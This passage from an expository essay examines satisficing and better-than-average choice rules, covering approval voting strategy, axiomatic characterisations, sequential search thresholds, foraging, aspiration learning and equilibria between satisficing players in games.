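- From {10, 9}, the average is 9.5 and the agent accepts only 10. Therefore v(10) > v(9).
- From {10, 5, 0}, the average is 5 and the agent accepts 5. The highest v on this menu therefore exceeds v(5) by at most δ({10, 5, 0}).
- From {10, 9, 5, 0}, the average is 6 and the agent rejects 5. The highest v on this menu therefore exceeds v(5) by more than δ({10, 9, 5, 0}).

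The slack did not decrease when 9 was added, so the highest v must have increased. Since 9 is the only new option, v(9) must be greater than v(10). This contradicts the choice from {10, 9}.

The contradiction also suggests an experiment. In Frick's model, an agent stops accepting an option only when an added option is better than everything already on the menu, whereas an agent following the better-than-average rule can do so even when the added option is second best. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could identify a person's favourite option from pairwise choices, add good but inferior options to a menu containing that favourite, and check whether the person starts rejecting options they used to accept.

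### Where the reference distribution comes from

So far the weights have been equal, but the agent may base its average on something else. The next table applies three reference distributions to the same five options.

| Reference distribution | Average | Accepted payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6 | 10, 9, 7 |
| Past choices: the 4 eight times in ten, the 0 twice | 3.2 | 10, 9, 7, 4 |
| Current policy: the 10 and the 9 equally often | 9.5 | 10 |

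Equal weights require no information about the agent, but they depend on how the options are listed. We can remove the effect of copies by dividing a single option's weight among them, so that three listings of the same hotel together count as one. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a copy. Two listings for one room are clearly copies, but it is unclear whether two similar rooms on different floors are.

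If the weights come from experience, an agent used to poor options accepts more than one used to good options. When the remembered options are no longer available, their average does not depend on the current menu, so it acts as a fixed threshold for that choice. The rule then no longer violates alpha and beta, but it may leave the agent with no acceptable option. Suppose a diner's meals over the past year average 6, and the only restaurants open tonight are worth 5 and 3. The diner rejects both. The threshold still changes over time as the agent gains experience, as it does in biologists' models of animals that compare a patch of food with their average rate of reward.

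The weights can also be the probabilities with which the agent currently chooses each option. The average is then the agent's expected payoff, and it accepts any option with a payoff at least that high. Suppose the agent starts by choosing each of the five options with equal probability. After each comparison, it drops the unacceptable options and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The average rises from 6 to about 8.7, then to 9.5, and finally to 10, when only the best option is left.

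The same happens on any finite menu. Unless all the remaining options have equal payoffs, the worst of them is below average and the agent drops it. With n options, only the best of the original options remain after at most n − 1 rounds. An agent that repeatedly compares its options with its own average payoff can therefore become a maximiser without looking for the best option. Some models of learning in games and some methods of training AI systems use this kind of comparison to adjust behaviour.

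The starting probabilities still matter. If the agent always chooses the option worth 7, its average is 7, and it would accept the options worth 9 or 10. But it never takes either, because it only redistributes probability among options it already chooses.

### Approval voting

Under approval voting, each voter votes for as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Brams and Fishburn, in *Approval Voting* (1978), analysed which ballots make sense whatever the other voters do. One ballot dominates another if it never leads to a worse result for the voter and sometimes leads to a better one. A voter who prefers a to b and b to c has only two undominated ballots, a alone or a and b together. The preference order alone does not determine whether the voter should approve b.

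The better-than-average rule applies to approval voting, which the economist Robert Weber proposed as a graduate student after similar candidates split the vote in two New York elections. His late-1970s work on the subject appeared as *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*. In the passages that endolith transcribed in *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*, he states that it is optimal to vote for every candidate whose utility is above average.

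To derive this, note that one extra vote can change the winner only if two candidates are almost tied for first place. Let p(j, k) be the probability that an extra vote for j decides such a contest between j and k. As Lehtinen (2008) sets out in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, following the political scientist Samuel Merrill, the expected gain from approving j is

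E(j) = Σ p(j, k)·[u(j) − u(k)],

where the sum runs over the other candidates. The voter should approve j if this is positive.

We can assess each candidate separately, even though the voter may approve several. If the voter approves both j and k, the terms for their contest are p(j, k)·[u(j) − u(k)] and p(j, k)·[u(k) − u(j)]. These cancel, as they should, because approving both candidates doesn't change the gap between their vote totals.

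Now suppose that all ties are equally likely, so that p(j, k) is the same number p for every pair. With n candidates whose average utility is ū,

E(j) = p·Σ [u(j) − u(k)] = p·n·[u(j) − ū].

This is positive exactly when j is better than the average candidate. If j is exactly average, the voter gains nothing either way, so approving j is optimal too.

For candidates worth 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0, the gains divided by p are 20, 15, 5, −10 and −30, so the voter approves the first three. Approving the candidate worth 7 hurts the voter if that candidate is tied with a better one, but it could also keep out the candidate worth 0. If the candidate worth 0 withdraws, the gain from approving the 7 falls from 5 to −2, and the voter should stop approving it. This violates alpha, as before, but here there is a good reason, since the voter no longer needs protection against the candidate worth 0.

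The voter in this example is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility who chooses among ballots, and the better-than-average rule describes the best ballot. A satisficer takes one of several acceptable options, while the voter approves every above-average candidate, much as Bouyssou and Marchant's banker approves every sound application. The result therefore doesn't directly support settling for any above-average option when only one can be taken, because the best option is also available.

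### When some ties are more likely than others

In his later article, also called *Approval Voting*, Weber uses equal probabilities for voters who know nothing specific about how others will vote. His example is a professional society electing an officer from a list of well-qualified nominees. Voters in most elections to public office, however, see polls before they vote.

Smith (2009), in *Range voting optimal strategy theorem*, shows what happens if each candidate has a winning chance P(j) and the probability of a tie between j and k is proportional to P(j)P(k). Up to a constant factor, the gain from approving j is then

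P(j)·Σ P(k)·[u(j) − u(k)] = P(j)·[u(j) − Σ P(k)u(k)],

since the winning chances sum to 1. The voter should approve the candidates who are better than the expected utility of the winner. This is still the better-than-average rule, with the winning chances as the reference distribution. Smith traces the result to work by Dale Hoffman, Merrill, and Brams and Fishburn in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

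If the polls show the candidates worth 4 and 0 tied and far ahead of the rest, the threshold is about 2, and the voter approves everyone except the candidate worth 0. If the candidates worth 10 and 9 are tied and far ahead instead, the threshold is about 9.5, and the voter approves only the candidate worth 10. In both cases the voter approves the better of the two leading candidates but not the other.

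With some other beliefs about ties, no threshold on utility works. Weber gives the case of four candidates, worth 10, 9, 4 and 0 to the voter, in which the only possible ties are between the best two or between the worst two. The voter should approve the candidates worth 10 and 4 but not the one worth 9. Approving the first helps it beat the 9, and approving the second helps it beat the 0. Weber excludes such cases by assuming that, for any two candidates i and j, the ratio p(i, k)/p(j, k) is the same for every third candidate k, where p(i, k) is the chance of a close race between i and k. The voter then never approves a candidate while rejecting a better one. Smith's model satisfies this assumption.

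Voters who ignore the polls and approve every candidate above their average utility may not make the result much worse. Lehtinen simulated elections with three candidates and 2,001 voters. In one version, voters followed this rule; in the other, they estimated the chances of each tie from noisy information about the vote. In both versions, approval voting usually elected the candidate with the highest total utility.

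### Axioms for the median, but not for the average

Alpha and beta characterise maximisation, and other conditions characterise the slack models. Economists have also found axioms for rules based on the median. In *On rationalizability of choice functions*, Gaertner and Xu (1999) characterise the rule of picking the middle option, as a voter does who always chooses the median candidate. They note that this behaviour violates most of the usual conditions on how choices change when a menu shrinks or grows.

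A closer relative of the better-than-average rule accepts the better half of the menu. Mahajne and Volij (2020), in *The individually acceptable choice correspondence*, study an agent that strictly ranks all the options and accepts an option if at least as many options rank below it as above it. From three options it accepts the top two, and from two options only the better one, so it also violates alpha. They show that two axioms characterise the rule:

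- **Size.** From a menu of n options, the agent accepts n/2 if n is even and (n + 1)/2 if n is odd.
- **No reversal.** If the agent accepts x and rejects y from one menu, it never accepts y and rejects x from another.

The proof builds the ranking from the top. It first shows, by induction on the number of options, that there is an option d that the agent accepts whenever it is available. The agent accepts a half, H, from the full set X. If X has at least two options, H is smaller than X, so by the induction hypothesis H contains an option d that the agent accepts from every menu within H that includes d. Between d and any other member of H, the agent accepts only d. From X, it accepts d and rejects everything outside H. The no-reversal axiom therefore rules out accepting any other option while rejecting d. Since the agent always accepts something, it accepts d whenever d is available.

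We then put d at the top of the ranking and rank the remaining options by induction. We still have to check the menus that contain d. If the rest of the menu has an even number of options, adding d increases the size of the accepted set by one, and the agent accepts d along with everything it accepted before. If the rest has an odd number, the size stays the same, so d displaces one option. Mahajne and Volij show that the displaced option must be the lowest-ranked one the agent previously accepted, by comparing the choice with one from a menu that omits both d and a rejected option.

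On the menu 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0, the better half and the better-than-average options are both 10, 9 and 7. If the 10 becomes 100, the average rises to 24 and only the 100 is above it, but the better half still has three members. The better half depends only on the order of the payoffs, while the average also depends on their sizes. This difference matters in voting. Weber measured the share of the possible gain over a randomly chosen winner that an election achieves, assuming many voters with independent, uniformly distributed utilities. With three candidates, approval voting achieves 87.5% if voters approve every candidate they rate above average, according to his later article. If every voter must instead approve exactly two of the three, his formula, which endolith reproduces, gives only 75%. A ballot of fixed size cannot show whether the voter likes the middle candidate almost as much as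 the first or hardly more than the last.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable set of axioms for the better-than-average rule in individual choice. The rule satisfies the no-reversal axiom but not the size axiom, which has no obvious simple replacement. *Threshold of Median Rank Solutions* characterises threshold rules that choose only the better of any two options, but both the average and the median satisfy its conditions when no two payoffs are equal. The nearest result is for groups. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* (Brandl and Peters, 2019) characterises a rule that combines many voters' rankings. A candidate's Borda score is the number of candidates ranked below it, summed over all voters, and the rule approves the candidates with above-average scores. With only one voter, the scores are evenly spaced because they come from ranks, so their average equals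 their median. We therefore cannot use the theorem to recognise a person who averages their own payoffs.

We can still test whether a finite set of observed choices fits the rule with equal weights. Treat the payoffs as unknown numbers. For each menu A with n options,

- n·u(x) ≥ Σ u(y) if the agent accepts x,
- n·u(x) < Σ u(y) if the agent rejects x,

where the sums run over A. These are linear inequalities, so a computer can quickly determine whether any payoffs satisfy them all.

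The test excludes some behaviour that an unrestricted threshold allows. Suppose an agent takes only y from {y, z}, accepts x from {w, x, y} and rejects x from {w, x, z}. Under the better-than-average rule, the first choice implies that z has a lower payoff than y. Replacing y with z in the larger menu therefore lowers the average, so x should still be acceptable. Since the agent rejects x, no payoffs can make all three choices fit the rule.

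## Taking the first acceptable option: search order and where the threshold comes from

A threshold determines which options a satisficer accepts, but not which of them it takes. Simon's agent takes the first acceptable option it comes across, so its choice also depends on the order in which it looks. As a procedure, satisficing has three steps:

1. Inspect the options one at a time.
2. Stop at the first option that reaches the threshold, and take it.
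3. If no option reaches the threshold, follow a fallback.

Models differ on what the agent does when no option meets the threshold. *Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017) describes a car buyer who goes back and buys the best car on the lot. In *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006), the agent takes the last option it saw, and in *Satisficing with a variable threshold* (Kovach and Ülkü, 2020), it takes nothing.

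### Choice from lists

Rubinstein and Salant replace the menu with a list, a menu whose options come in a definite order. The agent picks one option from every list. Their main condition, partition independence, requires that if the agent cuts a list in two, chooses from each part, and then chooses between the two winners, it ends up with the same option as when it chooses from the whole list.

A satisficer with a threshold of 7 meets this condition. From the list 4, 8, 3, 9 it takes the 8. If it splits the list in the middle and chooses from each half, it gets 8 and 9, and between those it again takes the 8. An agent that always takes the option furthest in value from the first one violates the condition. From 5, 0, 9 it takes the 0. If it splits the list after the 0 and chooses from each part, it gets 0 and 9, and between those it takes the 9.

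Rubinstein and Salant prove that a rule satisfies partition independence exactly when the agent maximises some ranking and breaks ties by position. Within each group of tied options, it must always take the first or always take the last. Their satisficer ranks all satisfactory options equally and above the rest, which also tie with each other. It takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option of all if none is satisfactory. This is the utility function with values 1 and 0 from the section on fixed thresholds, with a tie-breaking rule added.

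Suppose an observer knows the menu but not the order, and records for each menu every option that the agent takes under at least one order. Rubinstein and Salant show that, under partition independence, these sets satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which is equivalent to alpha and beta together. To the observer, the agent's choices therefore look like those of a maximiser who is indifferent between some options.

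### What the choices reveal

If the search order never changes, even the indifference disappears. Suppose options a, b and c are worth 3, 7 and 10, the threshold is 5, and the agent always looks at them in alphabetical order.

| Menu | The agent takes |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | b |
| {a, c} | c |
| {b, c} | b |
| {a, b, c} | b |

A maximiser who ranks b first, c second and a third would make exactly the same choices. An observer who sees only the menus and the final choices has no evidence of satisficing, and will wrongly conclude that the agent prefers b to c.

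The same is true of any number of options. We rank the acceptable options at the top, in the order the agent meets them, and the others below, in the order the fallback implies. Conversely, any maximiser whose ranking has no ties chooses like a satisficer who accepts everything and meets the options from best to worst.

When the search order varies, the choices vary too. The agent takes c whenever it meets c before b, but it never takes a when b or c is available. *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) studies agents of this kind, with fixed preferences and a random search order. Their choices can vary only among options that have some chance of being chosen from every set that contains them, and all their other choices must fit ordinary utility maximisation.

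Each search order corresponds to its own ranking. An exam question in Rubinstein (2011), *Exam Solutions*, similarly asks students to redescribe a satisficer as someone happy with the top option of any of several rankings. If the probabilities of the different search orders do not depend on the menu, the agent therefore fits a random utility model, in which it draws a ranking at random and picks the highest-ranked option available. Removing options then never makes a remaining one less likely to be chosen. Rubinstein and Salant prove that a rule has this property for every such random order exactly when it satisfies partition independence.

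An observer who sees the order of the options can detect satisficing directly, because the agent takes b from the list b, c and c from the list c, b. These choices still do not show which of the two is worth more. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, derives two further tests from records of the search itself. A satisficer should choose the last option it inspected, unless it has inspected them all, and the value of the best option it has seen should predict whether it keeps searching.

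### Random thresholds

A threshold that varies between occasions can reveal more than a fixed one. In Kovach and Ülkü's model, an agent draws a threshold at random, searches the menu in a fixed order, and takes the first option that reaches the threshold. If none does, the agent abstains. They show that two axioms characterise the resulting choice frequencies.

We can calculate these frequencies from the model. Let F(t) be the probability that the threshold is at most t. The agent takes x when the threshold is no higher than u(x) but higher than the payoff of every option before x. If m is the highest of those earlier payoffs, then

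Pr(the agent takes x) = F(u(x)) − F(m) if u(x) > m, and 0 otherwise.

For the first option on the list, the probability is just F(u(x)).

Suppose the options are worth 4, 9 and 7 in that order, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The agent takes the 4 with probability 0.4, takes the 9 with probability 0.5, and abstains with probability 0.1. It never takes the 7, because the 9 comes first and meets every threshold that the 7 meets. Without the 9, the agent takes the 7 with probability 0.3 and abstains with probability 0.3.

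The formula has two testable consequences. Adding an option at the end of the search order never changes how often the agent takes the earlier ones, and the chance of abstaining depends only on the best option in the menu.

The observer can also infer from these frequencies that the agent prefers the 9 to the 7, since the agent takes the 9 nine times in ten when nothing else is available and the 7 only seven times in ten. If the threshold never fell between 7 and 9, the two frequencies would be equal and the observer could not rank the options. Kovach and Ülkü note that choices generally reveal only part of the agent's preferences and search order, but they describe a special case in which choices reveal both completely. *A Model of Stochastic Choice From Lists* (Ishii, Kovach and Ülkü, 2020) presents a related model in which the search depth is random instead of the threshold.

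### Choosing one of the top k

Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues (2019), in *Order-k Rationality*, require only that the agent choose one of its k best options from each menu. The number k may depend on the menu, and k = 1 is maximisation. They show that several different procedures lead to exactly this behaviour. With five options and k = 2, the procedures are as follows:

- **Limited attention.** The agent notices at least four of the options and takes the best of those.
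- **Relative satisficing.** The agent accepts its two favourite options and takes whichever it meets first.
- **Sampling.** The agent inspects three options, then continues until it finds one better than all three. If it finds none, it goes back to the best of the three.

Each of these agents always chooses one of its top two options out of five. The inattentive agent picks the best of the four options it notices, which beats three others, and the sampler picks an option that beats the three it sampled. Each agent can end up with the second best. The inattentive agent may overlook the best option, the relative satisficer may meet the second best first, and the sampler may sample the three worst options and then meet the second best. An observer who sees only the menu and the final choice therefore cannot tell which procedure an agent follows. For choices from the top k of n options, the inattentive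 agent has to notice n − k + 1 options and the sampler has to sample n − k.

A relative satisficer must know which options are on the menu before it searches, but not where each one is. Barberà and colleagues give the example of an employer who knows what sort of applicants a given wage attracts, but has to read the files to find out which applicant is which. The sampler doesn't need to know the menu in advance, because it takes its threshold from the options it has seen.

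If k equals the size of the menu, any choice fits the model. Smaller values restrict behaviour and can reveal preferences, even though the agent may choose inferior options. Suppose k is 2, and an agent takes a from {a, b, c, e} and b from {a, b, c, d}. Then both a and b must be better than c. If c were better than a, it would be the only option better than a in the first menu, so b would be worse than a. But then a and c would both be better than b in the second menu, so b would not be in the top two. The same argument with a and b swapped shows that c is worse than b.

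Barberà and colleagues also give a quick test for larger data sets. The analyst first puts the options that the agent never chose at the bottom of a ranking. The analyst then adds, above them, every option that already has at least n − k options below it in each menu from which the agent chose it, where n is the size of that menu, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. The data fit the model if and only if every option ends up in the ranking. An analyst who assumes that the agent always picks from the top x% can therefore search for the smallest x that fits the data and use it to measure how good the agent's choices are.

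A more precise theory can be much harder to test. Barberà and colleagues prove that, with limited data, it is NP-hard to decide whether someone always chooses the second-best option under some ranking, as the diner does with wine prices. Probably no method can decide this quickly for every large dataset.

Groups can also choose from one member's top k. If one person shortlists r of n candidates and another picks the best of them, the winner is among the second person's top n − r + 1, because that person ranks at least r − 1 candidates below it. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2025) applies top-k choice to games.

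### How much memory the rule needs

In 1981, an internal American Airlines study found that travel agents booked the first flight on their computer screen 53% of the time, and a flight from the first page of results almost 92% of the time. Salant (2011) opens *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* with this example and attributes such behaviour to the difficulty of remembering what one has seen.

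Salant models the agent as an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. It reads a list one option at a time, and after each one it either stops and chooses, or moves to some state and continues. The state is its only record of the options it has passed, and he measures the complexity of a rule by the fewest states needed to carry it out.

A satisficer that takes the last option when none is satisfactory needs only one state, because it can judge each option without remembering the others. Salant proves that, conversely, every rule with one state is a satisficing rule of this kind. Dean's car buyer needs more memory because he may have to go back to the best unsatisfactory car.

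A maximiser choosing from n possible options needs n − 1 states. With four flights, it must remember which of the three worse flights is the best it has seen so far. It doesn't need a state for the best flight, because it can stop searching when it finds that one.

Salant also shows that any rule with fewer states than maximisation must depend on the order of the options. Suppose that order never affects the choice from a list of two options. The agent can then stop immediately at no more than one opening option, because if it stopped at both a and b, it would choose a from the list a, b and b from the list b, a. It must also go to a different state after each of the other opening options. If it preferred a to b but went to the same state after either, it would have to choose a on reading b in the list a, b. It would then also choose a on reading the second b in the list b, b, even though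 a is not on that list. The agent therefore needs at least n − 1 states.

Rules that save memory thus produce order effects. *Complexity and Procedural Choice* reports an experiment in which most subjects used rules with few states until a computer kept track of past events for them. Salant's measure counts states but leaves out the effort of finding the next option.

### The threshold as the value of continuing

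Salant next asks which rule is best for an agent with a given number of states. The options are independent draws from a known distribution, and after each draw the list ends with probability μ. An agent with one state should set its threshold at V, the payoff it can expect if it continues, and stop at the first option worth more than that.

For example, let payoffs be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent takes any option above V. If it meets an option below V, it ends up with that option anyway when the list ends there, and otherwise gets V on average. So

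V = (1 − V²)/2 + μV²/2 + (1 − μ)V²,

which gives V = 1/(1 + √μ). If μ is 1/4, the average list has four options and the threshold is about 0.67. If μ is 1/25, the average list has 25 options and the threshold is about 0.83. The agent should be more demanding when it expects to see more options.

With more memory, the threshold should rise during the search. The best rule with K states specifies K − 1 options to remember. When the agent meets one of them, it keeps that option as a fallback and can therefore raise its threshold. If the list ends before the agent finds anything above the new threshold, it takes the better of the fallback and the last option.

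This rule favours options near the start of the list, where the threshold is lowest. It sometimes also favours the last option, which the agent may accept after refusing better ones. Adding an option can make the agent worse off, because the new option may raise the threshold enough that the agent rejects a good option it would otherwise have taken.

In many searches, each further look costs time or money. Let X be the payoff of a new draw and c the cost of drawing. An agent that already has an option worth r improves its payoff by max(X − r, 0) if it draws once more. It should be indifferent between stopping and drawing when the expected improvement equals the cost:

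c = E[max(X − r, 0)].

The agent should continue searching if its best option so far is worth less than this r and stop if it is worth more. It only needs to look one draw ahead, because the expected gain from another draw can only fall as its best option improves. A draw that is not worth its cost now will therefore not be worth it later.

For payoffs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected improvement is (1 − r)²/2. Setting this equal to a search cost of c = 0.02 gives (1 − r)² = 0.04, so r = 0.8. On average, one draw in five reaches this threshold, so the agent makes five draws at a total cost of 0.1. The option it accepts is worth 0.9 on average, which leaves 0.8 after search costs. The threshold therefore equals the expected value of the whole search, as in Salant's model.

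If c falls to 0.005, r rises to 0.9. The threshold also depends on the spread of the payoffs. If each draw is worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average is still 0.5, but with a cost of 0.02 the threshold is 0.96, because the agent has more to gain by continuing.

These calculations assume that the supply of options never runs out. If the supply is finite and the agent can go back, it should keep the same threshold to the end and then take the best option it has seen, as Dean's car buyer does. If refused options disappear, the threshold should fall as the end approaches. With one draw left and a cost of 0.02, the agent should accept anything worth more than 0.48.

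An agent that waits for 0.8 could wait forever, although the probability of this is zero. *Decisions over Sequences* (Bhardwaj and Chatterjee, 2026) studies agents that must stop on every infinite sequence of options drawn from a finite set, and proves that such an agent always decides within some fixed number of options. If its searches could be arbitrarily long, at least one of the finitely many possible first options would have to begin arbitrarily long searches. The same argument gives a second option after that one, then a third, and so on. Together these options form a sequence on which the agent never stops, which contradicts the assumption. A satisficer that must always decide therefore needs a fallback that takes effect by a fixed time.

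### Foraging

For an animal looking for food, the main cost of taking one item is the time it could have spent on others. Suppose an item provides energy e and takes time h to handle, and the animal could otherwise gain energy at a long-run rate R. Handling the item costs the animal Rh in lost energy, so to maximise its long-run rate it should take the item only if e > Rh, or

e/h > R.

Suppose a bird finds a large insect after every 5 minutes of searching, on average. Each large insect provides 10 units of energy and takes 2 minutes to eat, so the bird gains 10 units every 7 minutes, or about 1.43 a minute. A small insect provides 3 units and takes 3 minutes to eat, or only 1 unit a minute, so the bird should ignore it.

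The bird should ignore small insects however common they are. If it met one after every 2 minutes of searching and ate them all, its overall rate would fall from 1.43 to about 1.21 units a minute. But if each large insect took 18 minutes of searching to find, the bird would gain only 0.5 units a minute by eating large insects alone, so it should eat the small ones too. Whether an item is good enough therefore depends on how often the animal finds better ones.

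### Is satisficing only maximisation with search costs?

These derivations support a common view among economists that a satisficer is simply a maximiser who accounts for search costs. In *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1*, Dean describes bounded rationality in this tradition as "optimizing behavior with additional constraints" and lists the economist George Stigler's 1961 work among the examples.

Simon's followers, including the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, reply that calculating the threshold requires knowledge that the agent lacks. To find r, the agent must know how likely each payoff above r is. Someone buying a first house has little idea of this, and may not know how much another month of viewings will cost. Working out the best threshold also takes effort, so a full calculation would have to include that effort, and then the effort of deciding how much effort to spend.

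Economists can include some of this ignorance in their models. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee cite Michael Rothschild's 1974 model, in which shoppers do not know the distribution of prices. But when the agent learns as it searches, the best rule may have no threshold. Suppose a visitor believes that either every café is worth 3, or half are worth 5 and half are worth 9. Each further visit costs 1. If the first café is worth 3, the visitor should stay, because all the others are the same. If it is worth 5, the visitor should try another, because the expected gain of 2 exceeds the cost of the visit. The visitor accepts 3 and refuses 5, which no satisficer would do. So maximisation with search costs is a broader theory than satisficing, and implies it only under certain conditions.

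A defender of the economists' view can answer that the agent does not need to calculate anything as long as its threshold is roughly right. The next table shows how precise the threshold must be when payoffs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each draw subtracts 0.02 from the payoff.

| Threshold | Average number of draws | Average payoff minus search costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.78 |
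| 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.58 |

An agent that sets its threshold at 0.7 loses only about 2% of what it could achieve. Large errors reduce the payoff more, especially when the threshold is too high, and an agent with a threshold above 1 never stops searching. Not knowing the distribution is therefore a serious problem mainly when the agent has no rough idea of what to expect.

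If the cost of each draw is constant and the distribution is known, the formula gives the same threshold r for menus of every size. But *Search and Satisficing*, by Caplin, Dean and Martin, reports a search experiment in which estimated thresholds rose with menu size, as Barberà and colleagues note. People's thresholds may respond to their circumstances without following the formula.

### Adjusting the aspiration level from experience

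An agent that cannot calculate its threshold may still be able to learn it. A simple rule that raises the aspiration level after good payoffs and lowers it after bad ones is

new aspiration = old aspiration + s × (latest payoff − old aspiration),

where s is between 0 and 1. With s = 0.25, an agent that aspires to 6 and receives 10 next aspires to 7. If it had received 2, it would next aspire to 5.

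Aspirations can also guide repeated choices. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose chances of paying out it does not know. *Satisficing* (2011) gives a model that, in certain bandit problems, determines how often the agent uses each arm in the long run.

In a basic version, the agent stays with an arm after a satisfactory payoff and switches after an unsatisfactory one. If arm A is satisfactory 80% of the time and arm B 60% of the time, the agent leaves A after 20% of uses and B after 40%. In the long run it must leave each arm equally often, so it uses A twice as much as B. It does better than chance without estimating any probabilities, but worse than an agent that always uses A. The rule also needs a suitable aspiration level. If no payoff satisfies the agent, it uses both arms equally, and if every payoff does, it stays with the arm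 it tried first.

For sequential search, the best threshold equals the value of the search, and this suggests a way to find it. *After a number of searches, the agent sets its threshold equal to its average payoff minus its average search costs.* With a threshold of t, that average is

N(t) = E[X | X ≥ t] − c/Pr(X ≥ t).

The threshold stops changing when N(t) = t. Multiplying both sides by Pr(X ≥ t) and rearranging gives c = E[max(X − t, 0)], which is the equation for r. In the example with evenly spread payoffs and c = 0.02, an agent that starts with a threshold of 0.5 moves to 0.71, then to about 0.79, and then to 0.80, using only a record of its own results.

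This is the same idea as comparing each option with the average under the agent's current policy, which can turn a better-than-average agent into a maximiser. A bird could likewise compare each insect with its own recent rate of gain. If it began by eating every insect and gained 1.21 units a minute, it would learn to ignore small ones, which provide only 1 unit a minute.

However, the agent must subtract its search costs from the payoffs. If it ignores these costs and sets its threshold at the average payoff of the options it has accepted, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.875, and continues towards 1. Its searches double in length with each rise.

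Learning a threshold this way also requires many similar searches. A bird that eats hundreds of insects a day makes enough of them, but a person who buys two houses in a lifetime has to rely on other people's experience or on a rule such as sampling a few houses first.

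## Several satisficers in one game

In a game, unlike in most of the examples so far, an option's payoff depends on what the other players choose. Game theorists usually assume that every player maximises, and they look for a Nash equilibrium. This is a profile (a list of one option for each player) in which no player could get a higher payoff by changing its own option while the others keep theirs.

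### Equilibrium between selection functions

Hedges and colleagues extend this idea to players with any selection functions. Let player i choose from the set Xᵢ, and let g(x) be the outcome of the profile x. If the other players' options stay fixed, player i faces an ordinary task:

uᵢ(a) = g(x with player i's option replaced by a).

The profile x is an equilibrium when xᵢ ∈ ψᵢ(uᵢ) for every player i, where ψᵢ is that player's selection function. Each player's option is then acceptable in the task that the others' options create. If every player maximises its own payoff, this is a Nash equilibrium, but the players can also follow different rules.

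Nardo gives the same definition in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* and notes that it does not require players to have beliefs about each other. An economist might explain the acceptable choices by the players' reasoning, and a biologist by natural selection.

For players with slack ε, the condition becomes

uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ max uᵢ − ε for every player i.

So no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own option, which is the standard definition of an ε-equilibrium. For example, two shopkeepers who would not change their prices for less than $10 a day can settle on any pair of prices where neither could gain more than $10 a day by changing only their own.

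Satisficers can have an equilibrium without randomising in games where maximisers have none. Suppose that in rock–paper–scissors a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Two maximisers have no such equilibrium, because at least one of them could always do better by switching moves. The average payoff of a player's three moves is 0 whatever the opponent does, so a tie is acceptable under the better-than-average rule. Two players who follow this rule therefore have three equilibria, one for each tie.

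The better-than-average rule does not guarantee an equilibrium, however. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match while the second wins if they differ. With only two options, the rule is the same as maximisation, so the loser always wants to switch. If every player has an anchor option, which is acceptable to them whatever the others do, then everyone choosing their anchor is an equilibrium in any game.

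Hedges and colleagues also consider a weaker definition, which requires only that the *outcome* of the profile be acceptable to each player. The two definitions agree when every player's rule is consequentialist, but they can disagree for the judges who only want to have voted for the winner. Suppose three such judges vote A, A and B, so A wins. The third judge could not have changed the result, so a win for A is the only outcome available to that judge, and the profile satisfies the weaker definition. But the third judge voted for the loser and would rather have voted for A. Hedges and colleagues therefore prefer the definition based on options, under which the only equilibria are the two unanimous votes.

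### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 | 2 |

A player always gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so two maximisers both defect and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. The players' choice rules determine whether any other profile is an equilibrium.

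| Rule | Acceptable options, whatever the other player does |
|---|---|
| Maximisation | Defect |
| Better than average, equal weights | Defect |
| Anchored on defection | Defect |
| Anchored on cooperation | Cooperate or defect |
| Slack of 1 | Cooperate or defect |

If the other player cooperates, the average payoff is 3.5, and if the other defects, it is 1.5. In both cases only defection reaches the average. Unequal weights don't change this unless all the weight is on cooperation, which means the player is anchored on it. For example, if cooperation has weight w < 1 and the other player cooperates, the average is 3w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − w, which is more than cooperation's payoff of 3.

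When both players are anchored on cooperation, all four profiles are equilibria. Mutual cooperation becomes possible, but the rule gives no reason to expect it more than mutual defection. If one player is anchored on cooperation and the other maximises, the maximiser defects, and the satisficer may still cooperate and receive a payoff of only 1.

These results assume that a task describes what each option would cause. Nardo sketches a speculative alternative in which the task describes what each option is *evidence* for. Suppose a player faces an exact replica of itself. The replica has probably made the same choice, so cooperation is evidence of a payoff of 3 and defection is evidence of a payoff of 2. A maximiser then cooperates, and so does a satisficer anchored on cooperation, because defection now falls below the anchor.

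Mixing the two kinds of task causes difficulties. In one of Nardo's examples, a satisficer that uses evidence plays a maximiser that considers only causes, and the two are almost certain to choose alike. The satisficer cooperates because it is anchored on cooperation, while the maximiser defects. As a reader of the post objected, this contradicts the assumption that they choose alike. If we exclude the profiles in which their choices differ, no equilibrium remains.

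### A group as a single agent

If we fix the players' rules and let the game vary, each game has a set of equilibria, possibly empty. The function that takes a game and returns this set is itself a selection function, whose options are whole profiles. Nardo calls it the Nash sum of the players' rules.

A group can lack properties that all its members have. In matching pennies, each maximiser accepts at least one option in every task, but the pair accepts no profile, so the group's rule is not total. In the prisoner's dilemma, two maximisers as a group accept only mutual defection, even though both prefer mutual cooperation.

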